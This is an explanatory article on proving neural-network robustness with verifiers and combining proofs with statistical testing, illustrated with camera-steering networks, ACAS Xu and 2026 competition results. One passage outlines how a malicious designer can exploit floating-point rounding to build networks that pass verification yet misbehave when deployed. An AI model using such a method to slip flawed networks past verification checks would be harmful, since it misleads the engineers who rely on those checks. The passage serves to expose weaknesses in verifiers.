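# Combining formal verification of neural networks with sampling-based testing, and acting when robustness cannot be certified

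## What do formal verification and sampling each tell you about a neural network?

A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as a camera image, into an output, such as a steering angle. Its behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numerical weights, which a training program adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody writes the rules down, so engineers cannot check a network by reading it, as they might check ordinary code. They have two main alternatives. In sampling-based testing, they run the network, or the whole vehicle that contains it, on chosen or randomly drawn cases and infer its failure rate from the results. In formal verification, they use a program called a verifier, which tries to prove that the network's output satisfies a property for every input in a defined set.

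In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) applied both methods to small networks that steer a simulated Tesla Model 3 using a single front camera. The car holds 20 mph, and the network sets the steering five times a second. The lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car 2.164 metres, so the car can drift 0.668 metres to either side before part of it leaves the lane. The researchers trained two networks for a highway and two for an arterial road. They tested each network on its own road in clear weather, fog, night and low sun, with three laps per condition, and failed any lap on which the car left its lane.

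A clean lap in fog is evidence that the network can hold the lane on that road, at the one fog density simulated. It is good evidence of its kind because each steering command moved the car and changed the next image, so small errors could build up. But the lap did not test thinner fog, which can be worse. For one of the networks, the most disturbing strength was about 40% of the full fog.

For the proof, Ghalan and colleagues captured a clear image and a foggy image from the same camera position, at points all along the road, and defined the set of every blend of the two, from no fog to full fog. The verifier then used bound propagation, which passes a whole range of inputs through the network's layers instead of one image at a time, to calculate limits that the steering output stays within for every blend. These limits hold for infinitely many fog strengths, but only for images in the set.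 The method could not cover rain, because the simulator draws it with a random element that a blend of two images cannot represent. The limits also apply only to the steering output, so the researchers needed a separate calculation of how far a steering error pushes the car sideways to determine whether the car would stay in its lane.

### The network inside the loop

*Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) breaks a vision-based autonomous system into four parts. A sensor, usually a camera, turns the scene into an image. A perception network estimates the vehicle's state from the image, for example its distance from the centre line. A controller turns that estimate into a command, and the dynamics are the vehicle's physical response. The vehicle's new position then determines the next image, and this full cycle is called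 the closed loop.

Each steering network above handles both perception and control. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a self-driving car with more stages, which also predicts how other road users will move, plans a path, and runs a separate monitor that can reject the plan.

Safety requirements usually concern the whole control loop. For an aircraft that taxis by camera, Mitra and colleagues give the requirement |cte| ≤ d, where cte, the cross-track error, is the distance from the centre line and d is the room available. This requirement does not refer to the network. A large perception error in a single frame may do no harm if the next frame corrects it, while a small error consistently in one direction can steer the aircraft off the taxiway. A proof about the network alone therefore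 does not show whether the aircraft will stay on the taxiway, and neither does the network's score on a set of test images.

### Properties, input sets and local robustness

A verifier needs a precisely stated property to prove. In *When to Trust AI*, Kwiatkowska and Zhang write a property as a condition on the input and a condition on the output that must hold whenever the input condition does. The inputs that satisfy the input condition form the input set.

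Sometimes the input set has a direct physical meaning. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest between verifiers. One of the contest's standard problems is ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks that tell aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network takes five numbers that describe the flight situation, so an engineer can define an input set as a range of situations. This is much harder with images, because there is no formula for "all photographs of a foggy road", and researchers usually settle for the neighbourhood of one particular image.

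The standard property there is local robustness: the network's decision stays the same for every input within a stated distance of a given input. A network f is locally robust at an input x, for a distance ε, if

for all x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, f(x′) = f(x).

Here ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two inputs, which for images is often the largest change in any single pixel's brightness. Networks can violate this property badly. For example, Kwiatkowska and Zhang reproduce a dashboard photograph of a red traffic light that a network classifies as green after a single pixel is changed to green. When the output is a number, such as a steering angle, requiring exact equality would be too strict, so the property instead requires the output to stay within a tolerance.

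The usefulness of the proof depends on ε, which someone has to choose. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022) points out that a proof for a tiny ε has little bearing on real robustness, while a large ε includes images that should get a different output. Ghalan and colleagues add that a neighbourhood large enough to contain a night-time version of an image also contains images that no camera could produce, so they used blends of rendered scenes instead.

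### What a verifier can answer

A verifier is sound if it never reports a property as proved when the property is false. It is complete if, given enough time, it always settles the question with a proof or a counterexample. In practice it gives one of three answers:

- **Proved:** the property holds for every input in the set.
- **Refuted:** the verifier has found a counterexample, an input in the set that breaks the property. Anyone can confirm it by running the network on that input.
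- **Undecided:** the verifier ran out of time, or its approximations were too coarse to settle the matter.

A network is certified for an input set when a sound verifier has proved the property for that set. Certification does not imply regulatory approval, as Ghalan and colleagues say of their own certificates. A network is not certified if nobody has obtained a proof, either because a counterexample exists or because the verifier could not decide.

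Undecided cases are hard to eliminate because the verification problem is NP-hard. In practice, every known complete method can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Meng and colleagues explain that designers generally have to give up soundness, completeness or a reasonable running time. Recent tools mostly give up completeness. The winning tool in the main track of the 2026 competition still correctly settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

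A verifier can give wrong answers even if its algorithm is sound, because the software has bugs. The competition's organisers award 10 points for a correct answer and deduct 150 for a wrong one, yet the fourth-placed tool gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one.

A network running in a car can also behave differently from the one that was verified, because verifiers generally assume exact arithmetic and computers round. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give a small example: 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 comes to 1 in double precision and 0 in single precision. They used such differences to build networks that pass verification and then misbehave on particular hardware or software, and all the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. The attack requires a malicious designer, but even without one, a proof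 applies to a deployed network only if someone has also accounted for the arithmetic of the computer that runs it.

Testing many inputs without finding a failure is a kind of sampling, however thorough the search, so it is unsound to report "proved" on that basis. One competition entrant, SobolBox, works roughly like this, using an optimiser to seek out the worst cases. Its developer calls its positive answers "high-confidence but unsound".

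### What a clean test record shows

Sampling estimates how often a system fails, which depends on how often each situation comes up. The operating conditions list the roads, weather, speeds and other circumstances in which a system is meant to work. An operational profile goes further and gives each situation a probability. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, define the failure probability per scenario as

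θ = ∫ I(x) · Op(x) dx,

where I(x) is 1 if scenario x causes a failure and 0 otherwise, and Op(x) is the probability density of meeting that scenario in operation. If testers draw scenarios from Op, the share that fail is an estimate of θ.

Safety-critical systems often pass every test, but their probability of failure per trial, θ, may still be above zero. If the trials are independent, the chance that all n pass is (1 − θ)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on θ is the value at which this chance drops to 5%. Solving (1 − θ)ⁿ = 0.05 gives θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the exact limit that *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives for small medical trials. Because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the limit is very close to 3/n once n is reasonably large.

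If a network has no failures in 3,000 independent, representative trials, its failure rate is below about 3/3,000, or one in 1,000, at 95% confidence. (The exact limit is 0.0998%.) That is a weak result for a steering network, because at five decisions a second, one bad decision in 1,000 would mean one every 200 seconds on average. Stronger claims need proportionately more trials. Ghalan and colleagues cite a rate of one fatal accident per 662 million kilometres for an interstate. By the 3/n rule, it would take about 2 billion kilometres without a fatal accident to show that a car does no worse. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) estimates that demonstrating reliability in terms of deaths and injuries would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions.

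The arithmetic also rests on assumptions that driving data easily violate, starting with independence. Salako and Muhammad count each decision of a safety monitor as one trial, but concede that successive decisions are linked, so independence is "only approximate, at best". At five decisions a second, a ten-minute drive yields 3,000 decisions, but if they all come from the same foggy stretch of road, they provide far less evidence than 3,000 independent trials would.

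Zhao and colleagues note that a software update or a new environment can undermine the assumption of a constant failure rate, so a record from last year's software on dry roads does not automatically apply to this year's software in winter. Many testers also concentrate on dangerous scenarios. This is a sensible way to look for faults, but testers can't estimate the failure rate on the road from the share of these scenarios that fail unless they know how often each kind occurs there. Developers may also tune a system to pass the tests, in which case a clean record partly reflects that tuning. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) includes this possibility in its model.

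The inference from sampling fails completely when an adversary chooses the inputs, because the failure rate is an average over ordinary operation. The altered pixel in the traffic-light photograph might not occur by chance in a lifetime of driving, but someone who knows about it and can tamper with the image can produce it every time.

### Stable but wrong

Local robustness means that a network's decision is stable, not that it is correct. A network that steers straight ahead for every image is perfectly robust, but it will drive off the road at a bend. In the fog study, the proof limits how far the steering can move from the same network's output on the clear image, which the researchers call "a reference and not ground truth". If the network steers badly in clear weather, a certificate for fog confirms only that it steers about as badly in fog. The clear-weather laps tested whether it steers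 well in the first place.

Judging whether a network's output is correct requires information from outside the network, usually labelled examples. Kwiatkowska and Zhang's definition of robustness requires every input near x to receive the true class of x, which is stricter than requiring agreement with f(x). Researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and that a verifier also certifies. One network in the 2026 competition, which sorts small photographs into ten classes, classifies 83.54% of 10,000 test images correctly. When every pixel may shift by up to 2 of 255 brightness steps, its certified accuracy is 66.04%, and the verifier ran out of time on another 6.58%. The 66.04% is still a result from a sample, because each proof covers only inputs near one test image.

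### The two methods compared

*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, lists the lack of formal guarantees among the weaknesses of testing. For verification, it lists poor scaling and difficulty with properties that have no formula, which would include "there is a pedestrian ahead". How hard a network is to verify depends on more than its number of weights. The largest network in the 2026 competition has 138 million weights, but some of its test problems let only a single pixel vary. The competition's image transformers, which have a more complicated design, have about 70,000 weights.

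| | Formal verification | Sampling-based testing |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Every input in a defined set, and nothing outside it | The cases run, plus an estimated failure rate for similar cases |
| What it assumes | A sound verifier, an input set that matches the real disturbance, and a deployed network that computes what the verifier analysed | Independent trials, drawn from the conditions of actual use, and a reliable way to tell when a trial has failed |
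| Access needed | The network's structure and weights | The ability to run the system and judge the results |
| Size of system | Up to 138 million weights in the 2026 competition, and much less for complicated designs; networks with billions of weights are generally out of reach | Complete vehicles and aircraft, though very low failure rates need enormous numbers of trials |

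## How does a verifier prove something about every input in a set?

The fog proof relied on bound propagation, one of several ways to calculate limits on a network's output that hold across a whole input set. If the worst value within those limits satisfies the property, then the property holds for every input in the set. The main methods differ in how tight their limits are and how long they take.

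### A network small enough to check by hand

Most networks that verifiers handle consist of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants and then usually applies ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Take a network with one input and two ReLUs:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

When x is positive, the first term equals x and the second is zero. When x is negative, the first is zero and the second equals −x. So y is the absolute value of x. Suppose the input set is every x from −1 to 1 and the property is y ≤ 1.5. The property is true because y never exceeds 1 on this set.

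The simplest method, interval arithmetic, tracks only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. Both x and −x range from −1 to 1, so each ReLU ranges from 0 to 1 and their sum, y, ranges from 0 to 2. Since 2 is more than 1.5, the answer is "undecided". The upper limit of 2 is valid but loose. To reach it, x would have to be 1 and −1 at once, but interval arithmetic does not track that both terms depend on the same x.

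Straight lines do keep that record. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never rises above the line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. Adding the two gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1,

which proves the property.

Splitting the interval at 0 also works, because interval arithmetic succeeds on each half even though it fails on the whole interval. For x from −1 to 0, the first term is 0 and the second is at most 1, so y ≤ 1. For x from 0 to 1, the first term is at most 1 and the second is 0, so again y ≤ 1.

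All three calculations used the same network and property, so the undecided answer came from a loose method rather than a bad network. The property y ≤ 0.9, however, is false, so no sound method can prove it, and running the network at x = 1 refutes it.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation extends the first calculation to a full network. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe it as passing a box through the layers:

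1. Describe the layer's possible inputs by a centre c and a radius r for each number.
2. If the layer computes Wx + b, the new centre is Wc + b and the new radius is |W|r, where |W| is the table of weights with the minus signs removed.
3. Apply ReLU to the lowest value (centre minus radius) and the highest value (centre plus radius).
4. Use the midpoint and half the gap as the centre and radius for the next layer.

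For a classifier, the verifier does this for the correct class's lead over each other class. If the lowest possible value of every lead is above zero, the classifier picks the correct class for every input in the box.

The method takes little compute, with two multiplications by the weights per layer instead of the one in an ordinary run of the network. It is sound but incomplete, and its limits tend to get looser with each layer because it treats the numbers in each box as if they could vary independently.

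### Linear relaxation

The CROWN family of methods extends the straight-line calculation. If the input z of a ReLU can range from l to u, with l below zero and u above it, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1.

With l = −1 and u = 1, the upper line is (z + 1)/2, as used above. If z cannot change sign, the ReLU is a straight line, so it adds no error.

The verifier replaces each ReLU with its two bounding lines. It then works back from the output, substituting one layer at a time, until the output lies between two linear functions of the network's input. The highest value of a linear function over a box is easy to find by setting each input to its upper end if its coefficient is positive and to its lower end if it is negative.

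This method is also sound, but the gap between the lines makes it incomplete. A refinement called α-CROWN narrows the gap by adjusting the slopes α. The amount of computation grows with the number of neurons and layers, because the verifier must find l and u for every ReLU before it can draw the lines. Depth also makes the limits looser. Ghalan and colleagues found that deeper steering networks had certified limits 2.3 to 3.7 times as wide as shallower ones with the same number of neurons, so they added capacity by widening their networks.

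SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entrant in the 2026 verification competition, gives an idea of how much linear relaxation can prove by itself. It searches for counterexamples, tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and then stops. Ladner and colleagues report that it proved 544 properties in the main track, while the winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982. The gap varied widely by problem. SuperSimple obtained 120 of the winner's 121 proofs for a set of malware classifiers, but only 54 of 139 for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks.

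### Branch and bound

Most of the winner's advantage comes from splitting, which researchers call branch and bound. The verifier calculates limits for the whole set. If those limits neither prove nor disprove the property, it divides the problem in two and calculates new limits for each part. It discards a part once it proves the property there and keeps dividing the rest. It also tests inputs that seem likely to violate the property, since a single counterexample disproves it.

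The verifier can split the range of an input, as in the worked example, or it can split a ReLU into two cases, one where the ReLU's input is positive and one where it is negative. PyRAT, which came third in the competition, splits inputs for small problems and ReLUs for larger networks. Splitting inputs works well for ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, but less well for images, which have thousands of pixels to choose from.

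Branch and bound can make an incomplete method complete. Once a branch fixes the state of every ReLU, the network is linear there, so the method no longer has to approximate it. But if n ReLUs can change state within the input set, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, so 30 such ReLUs can give more than a billion branches. A larger input set lets more ReLUs change state, which increases the computation needed. Tighter limits reduce it because they let the verifier discard branches earlier.

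### Exact solving

A constraint solver searches the set for an input that breaks the property. If it can show that no such input exists, the property holds for every input in the set.

In one common form, mixed-integer programming, each ReLU that could change state gets a variable that is 1 when the ReLU is on and 0 when it is off. For the two-neuron network, the solver looks for an x with y > 1.5. If only the first ReLU is on, y = x, and if only the second is on, y = −x. Both values are at most 1. If both are off, or both are on, which can happen only at x = 0, then y = 0. No combination reaches 1.5, so the property holds.

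Real solvers avoid trying every combination. NeuralSAT, for example, uses a technique from solvers for logic puzzles. When it finds that some combination of ReLU states is impossible, it records the conflict and skips every other case that contains it. These methods are complete, but in the worst case their running time also grows exponentially with the number of undecided ReLUs.

One of the competition's problem sets shows why this is probably unavoidable. Its designer converted 100 random logic formulas into ReLU networks, so that a counterexample exists exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore also solve such formulas quickly, and no known method is fast on all of them.

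Verification is often much faster than the worst case. When researchers first verified the ACAS Xu properties, each took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. Strong tools also combine methods. On smaller networks, the winner narrows the ranges with bound propagation and then uses mixed-integer programming.

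### Lipschitz certificates

If a function has Lipschitz constant K, moving its input by a distance d changes its output by at most Kd. Suppose a classifier's top class leads the runner-up by a margin m at some input, and its lead over each other class has Lipschitz constant K. If m > Kε, the classifier makes the same decision for every input within distance ε of that input.

A simple way to obtain K is to multiply the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a distance. The resulting bound can be very loose. In the two-neuron network, each layer stretches distances by up to √2, so the product is 2, although the output never changes faster than the input. Starting from x = 0, where y = 0, the certificate gives y ≤ 2 for every x within a distance of 1, which again leaves the answer undecided.

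*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) reduces this looseness by training the network to have a small calculated limit on its sensitivity. These networks, called GloRo nets, have an extra output that means "not certified". It wins whenever the top class's lead is too small, and training penalises it. In standard networks, the sensitivity measured around real inputs is close to 0% of the calculated limit, which makes the limit useless. In GloRo nets it is 6% to 35%, so the limit is still roughly 3 to 17 times the measured sensitivity.

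The method is incomplete, but it needs very little computation per input. Most of the work is in calculating K, which depends only on the weights and so is calculated once. After that, each certificate takes one run of the network and a comparison, which is fast enough to repeat while a system is operating.

### Training a network to be certifiable

GloRo nets are one example of certified training, which trains a network to be easier to verify. The more common approach uses interval bound propagation. For each training image, the program calculates an upper limit on the error anywhere in the surrounding box, then adjusts the weights to lower that limit. Adversarial training, an older alternative, searches the box for a bad input and trains on that. It makes networks harder to fool but doesn't guarantee robustness, because the search may miss the worst input.

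Kaulen and colleagues note that interval bound propagation currently gives the best results in training, even though its limits are loose. Two newer variants, SABR and MTL-IBP, combine it with a search for adversarial inputs.

This lowers ordinary accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Kaulen and colleagues tuned each method for a range of trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy. The table shows two of their networks for each of three tests. CIFAR-10 consists of small photographs in 10 classes, and Tiny ImageNet consists of slightly larger ones in 200 classes.

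| Test images and permitted change per pixel | Higher ordinary accuracy (ordinary / certified) | Higher certified accuracy (ordinary / certified) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 81.96% / 64.11% (SABR) | 79.87% / 64.54% (MTL-IBP) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.06% / 34.26% (SABR) | 50.98% / 35.35% (plain interval bounds) |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 42.10% / 27.42% (SABR) | 39.75% / 30.67% (MTL-IBP) |

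Networks with ordinary training routinely exceed 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but networks trained to be certified against barely visible changes of 8/255 are wrong almost half the time. Progress has stalled for changes of that size, and the oldest of these methods remains competitive. Simple images are much easier. On handwritten digits, one network reached 98.52% ordinary accuracy and 94.00% certified accuracy with a permitted change of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

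Even these figures probably look somewhat better than they should, because Kaulen and colleagues followed common practice and tuned their networks on the same images they used for the final test. When they tuned on separate images for CIFAR-10, the results were nearly always worse.

Certified accuracy can also be low because the verifier runs out of time. The CIFAR-10 network described in the previous section had 66.04% certified accuracy, with 6.58% of cases timed out. Ladner and colleagues also report results for a wider version, which has higher ordinary accuracy (85.37%) but only 60.28% certified accuracy, with 14.33% of cases timed out. If all the timed-out cases were robust, the share of robustly correct images would be 72.62% for the first network and 74.61% for the second. The wider network might therefore be more robust but harder to verify.

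More computing time may not help much. For one group of CIFAR-10 networks, Kaulen and colleagues cut the time limit from 1,000 seconds per image to 100. Total computing time fell from 1,311 hours to 208, and the set of best compromises stayed the same.

### How far verifiers reach in 2026

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 16 sets of problems in the competition's main track, and a year later there were 24. The 2026 winner ran on a rented machine with one graphics processor. The table shows its results on seven of the sets.

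| Networks | Weights | Time limit per problem | Proofs | Counterexamples | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 186 of 186 |
| Aircraft taxiing controller joined to an image generator | 203,000 | 15 minutes on average | 59 | 1 | 60 of 60 |
| Small image transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 123 of 200 |
| Classifiers for small photographs, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 160 of 200 |
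| Networks with certified training, mostly hard cases | Not given | 6 minutes on average | 27 | 11 | 38 of 60 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with two-valued weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 8 minutes | 0 | 36 | 36 of 45 |
| VGG16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 18 of 18 |

The winner's overall score of 94% is useful for comparing tools on a particular collection of problems, but an engineer cannot read it as the chance of certifying a new network. Almost a third of the 3,373 problems concern sentence classifiers with about 4,000 weights, and the winner solved all of those. Without them, its score is 91%. The organisers of some sets removed the problems that plain CROWN could solve, which makes those sets harder than a random selection.

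When Meng and colleagues surveyed the field in 2022, most studies dealt only with plain, fully connected networks. The range of designs has since widened. The 2026 problems include a simplified object detector that takes images of 52 by 52 pixels. Verifiers must prove that the detector still finds the same object with at least one of its boxes after a small change to the image, and the winner proved this in 66 of 72 cases.

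AI has also made verifiers faster to build. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University used Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, to build the second-placed tool, Vibecheck, in two months. Vibecheck solved 3,108 problems without a recorded error.

### False proofs

A proof is harder to check than a counterexample. When tools disagree, the competition's organisers accept the proof unless a rival supplies a valid counterexample. A false proof can therefore score points if rivals can't find a counterexample.

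Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench* to test whether verifiers report false proofs. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify certain planted inputs while resisting attack elsewhere nearby. Standard attacks failed to find 206 of these planted counterexamples. Any verifier that reported a proof for one of these cases had to be wrong.

Three well-known tools did so: α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. The first two did so because they relied on the same software library, which wrongly assumed that the averaging windows never overlap in a type of layer that averages neighbouring values. The library's developers fixed the bug once they had the test cases. Two verifiers that agree may be repeating the same error, so a second check is more useful if it uses a tool with separate code.

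Results on the image transformers in the 2026 competition show how hard it is to rule out such errors. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while the winner managed 123. The designers had removed nearly all the problems with findable counterexamples, so no rival could refute the other 77. Those proofs may be correct, but Zhou and colleagues recount that Marabou also reported 100% on a transformer set in 2023, and its proofs turned out to be unsound. The organisers' long-term remedy is to require each tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

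### Which images belong in the set?

The specification problem is that even a perfect verifier proves only the property it is given. For images, the usual input set is a pixel ball, a neighbourhood of one image, which is a poor match for the real world.

Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, and a patch of road has brightness 0.6 by day and 0.1 at night. A ball around the day image must have a radius of at least 0.5 to contain the night image. But an image with every pixel at 0.5 lies within 0.5 of every possible image. The ball therefore contains this uniform grey image, which shows no road, along with many patterns of noise that no camera would produce.

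No useful network can pass such a test. Suppose the car should steer left in one day image and right in another. The balls around both images contain the same grey image, and the network can give only one answer for it. The property is therefore false for at least one of the balls, even if the network drives well at night. A radius of 0.5 is also about 16 times 8/255, the radius at which certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is only about 35%.

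Ghalan and colleagues conclude that engineers can learn nothing about real disturbances from a limit calculated over such a ball. This is true when the proof fails, since it may fail only because of impossible images. A successful proof would also cover the real night image, but the grey image shows why we shouldn't expect one. *Science of Safe AI* similarly criticizes robustness research for often focusing on small pixel changes when the practical threats are rain, fog and physical alterations to the scene.

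One response is to derive the input set from a physical cause, such as camera movement. For a set of indoor-robot problems in the 2026 competition, the designers worked out the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes as the camera moves slightly, and used those ranges as the input set. The winner solved 99 of the 100 problems, but the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre. The input set also still lets each pixel vary independently, so it includes images that no camera position would produce.

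Another approach is to describe the images with a few numbers, as Ghalan and colleagues did with blends of a clear and a foggy image. The taxiing problems in the competition use a second neural network that generates runway images. Joining it to the controller forms a single network with four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers for other variation in the image. Nine tools solved all 60 problems. The proofs cover every image the generator can produce from the input ranges being checked, so they apply to a real taxiway only as far as the generator reproduces what the aircraft's camera would see there.

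## Can proofs and samples be combined when evaluating one network?

Engineers can combine proofs and samples in several ways, and the results are not equally certain. A deterministic guarantee, such as a proof from a sound verifier, is always true if its assumptions are. A statistical guarantee has a stated chance of error. For example, a method that produces 95% confidence limits will produce a false limit at most 5% of the time. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) also distinguishes "sound" algorithms from "probably sound" ones, whose proofs are valid only with a probability fixed in advance. A calculation that includes any statistical step gives a statistical guarantee.

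### Certifying a neighbourhood around each random sample

The simplest combination requires a labelled random sample from the operating conditions, a distance ε and a sound verifier:

1. Draw n inputs at random and run the network on each.
2. Compare each answer with the label.
3. Ask the verifier whether the answer stays the same for every input within distance ε.
4. Count a success only if the answer is correct and the verifier certifies it. A timeout counts as a failure.

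The share of successes is the certified accuracy described earlier. Hoeffding's inequality extends it from the sample to everything the operating conditions might produce. If n independent results each lie between 0 and 1, the chance that their average exceeds the true average by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²). Setting this chance to 5% gives

t = √(ln 20 / 2n).

Suppose 8,200 of 10,000 samples are correct and certified. Then t is 0.0122, so at 95% confidence the true share is at least 80.7%. (An exact binomial calculation gives a slightly better limit, about 81.3%.)

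The guarantee for each of the 8,200 neighbourhoods is deterministic, while the 80.7% is statistical. Together they limit how far an attacker can reduce the network's accuracy, which ordinary sampling cannot do. If an attacker can move each new input by at most ε, without changing its true class, the network will still classify at least 80.7% of inputs correctly.

The result doesn't identify which new inputs belong to the 80.7%. Finding out requires running the verifier on each one, which a system could do while operating to decide when to use a fallback. The network doesn't necessarily fail on the remaining 19.3%, because the verifier may have been unable to prove robustness for some inputs where it holds. The calculation is invalid if developers tuned the network on the sampled images, as is common in research on certified training.

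*gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) uses a similar procedure but estimates robustness around each image by sampling instead of proving it, so it can treat the network as a black box. It tests a network with about 800,000 weights on 100 images from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, which took under 21 minutes per class. Average robustness scores ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for aeroplanes.

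Levy and colleagues' error margins are probably too narrow. Hoeffding's inequality needs limits that every score must fall within, but they used five standard deviations either side of the average, estimated from the scores themselves. With the true limits of 0 and 1, a sample of 100 images has a margin of 12 percentage points at 95% confidence. All the aeroplane images showed the Airbus A320-200, so the aeroplane score may not apply to aeroplanes in general.

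Sampling around every image can be slow when failures are rare. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes a faster method that searches in detail for rare failures around some of the images, then fits a straight line to predict the risk around the others from how decisively the network classifies them. The result then also depends on how well the line fits.

### Proving part of the input space and sampling the rest

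A second approach uses the proof to reduce the number of trials. Let c be the share of operating inputs that fall in a certified region, q the failure rate inside that region and r the failure rate outside it. The total failure rate is

θ = c·q + (1 − c)·r.

Suppose the region contains 95% of inputs and the proof rules out every relevant failure there, so the failure rate inside the region, q, is 0. Testers then run 3,000 independent trials on inputs from the remaining 5% and see no failures. By the 3/n rule, the failure rate outside the region, r, is below about 0.001 at 95% confidence, so the total failure rate is below about 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005, or one in 20,000. Sampling alone would need about 60,000 failure-free trials to show this.

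How much work this saves depends on where the inputs come from. In a simulator, testers can generate 60,000 situations with little computation, discard the roughly 57,000 in the certified region and simulate only the rest. On a real road, the car would have to encounter about 60,000 situations to find 3,000 outside the region, so the proof would not reduce the amount of driving needed.

The 5% is also an estimate, since nobody has an exact formula for how often each situation occurs on the road. *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results* (Walker and Lomuscio, 2024) estimates the certified share from a separate random sample and uses the pessimistic end of a confidence interval. If the interval is wrong with probability α and the failure test with probability δ, the combined chance of error is at most δ + α(1 − δ). Two 95% limits therefore give about 90% confidence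 overall.

For example, suppose 500 of 10,000 random inputs fall outside the certified region. To keep 95% confidence overall, testers can calculate the limits on the uncertified share and on r at 97.5% confidence each. The uncertified share is then at most 5.5%, and after 3,000 failure-free trials, r is at most 0.00123. The limit on the total failure rate rises from 0.00005 to about 0.000067. Without a proof, reaching the same limit would take about 45,000 failure-free trials.

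A larger error arises if the proof covers the wrong property. Local robustness doesn't guarantee a correct answer, so q may not be zero. If the network is consistently wrong on one in 1,000 certified inputs, those inputs add 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.00095 to the failure rate, which is 19 times the limit calculated above.

Walker and Lomuscio develop only the theory, and they note that its usefulness depends on verifying regions that contain a significant share of real inputs. This is a serious obstacle for cameras, because a new photograph of the same road will almost always differ from an old one by more than 2/255 in at least one pixel. Thousands of certified pixel balls may therefore contain almost no future images. The method is much better suited to networks with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu.

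### When the input distribution is known

If engineers can write down the probability of each input, they can calculate guaranteed limits on the failure rate without any statistical error. The verifier divides the input space into boxes and sorts them into safe, unsafe and undecided. The failure rate is at least the total probability of the unsafe boxes, and at most 1 minus the total for the safe boxes.

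The two-neuron network from the previous section, y = |x|, shows how this works. Suppose x is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1, and an output is safe if y ≤ 0.9. The true probability of a safe output is 90%.

| Boxes, by the size of x | Proved safe | Proved unsafe | Guaranteed range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split at 0.75 | 75% | 0% | 75% to 100% |
| Split again at 0.875 | 87.5% | 0% | 87.5% to 100% |
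| Split again at 0.9375 | 87.5% | 6.25% | 87.5% to 93.75% |

More splits bring the limits closer to 90%. The algorithm of Boetius and colleagues does this with bound propagation. It took 21 seconds on average on a set of ACAS Xu problems, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier tool.

Random samples can help choose the splits. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, run the network on sampled inputs, keep mostly those whose outputs are near the safety limit, and fit a decision tree that separates safe from unsafe areas. CROWN then checks each box in the tree. The algorithm repeats these steps on the most probable undecided box until the total probability of the undecided boxes is small enough. They report that the algorithm is up to ten times as fast as basic branch and bound.

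Bad samples would make this algorithm slower but not unsound, because the verifier checks every box that counts towards the limits. The guarantee still depends on the assumed distribution of disturbances. Li and colleagues use a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, and if real disturbances follow a different one, the calculated range may not contain the real failure rate. Splitting the inputs is also impractical for raw images, as it is in ordinary branch and bound.

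### Treating robustness as a probability

Local robustness fails if there is a single counterexample, however unlikely. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, argue that this is too strict when nobody is attacking the system. They also point out that it covers only the inputs someone chose to check. Their alternative, probabilistic robustness, considers pairs of inputs x and x′ drawn from the operating conditions and requires

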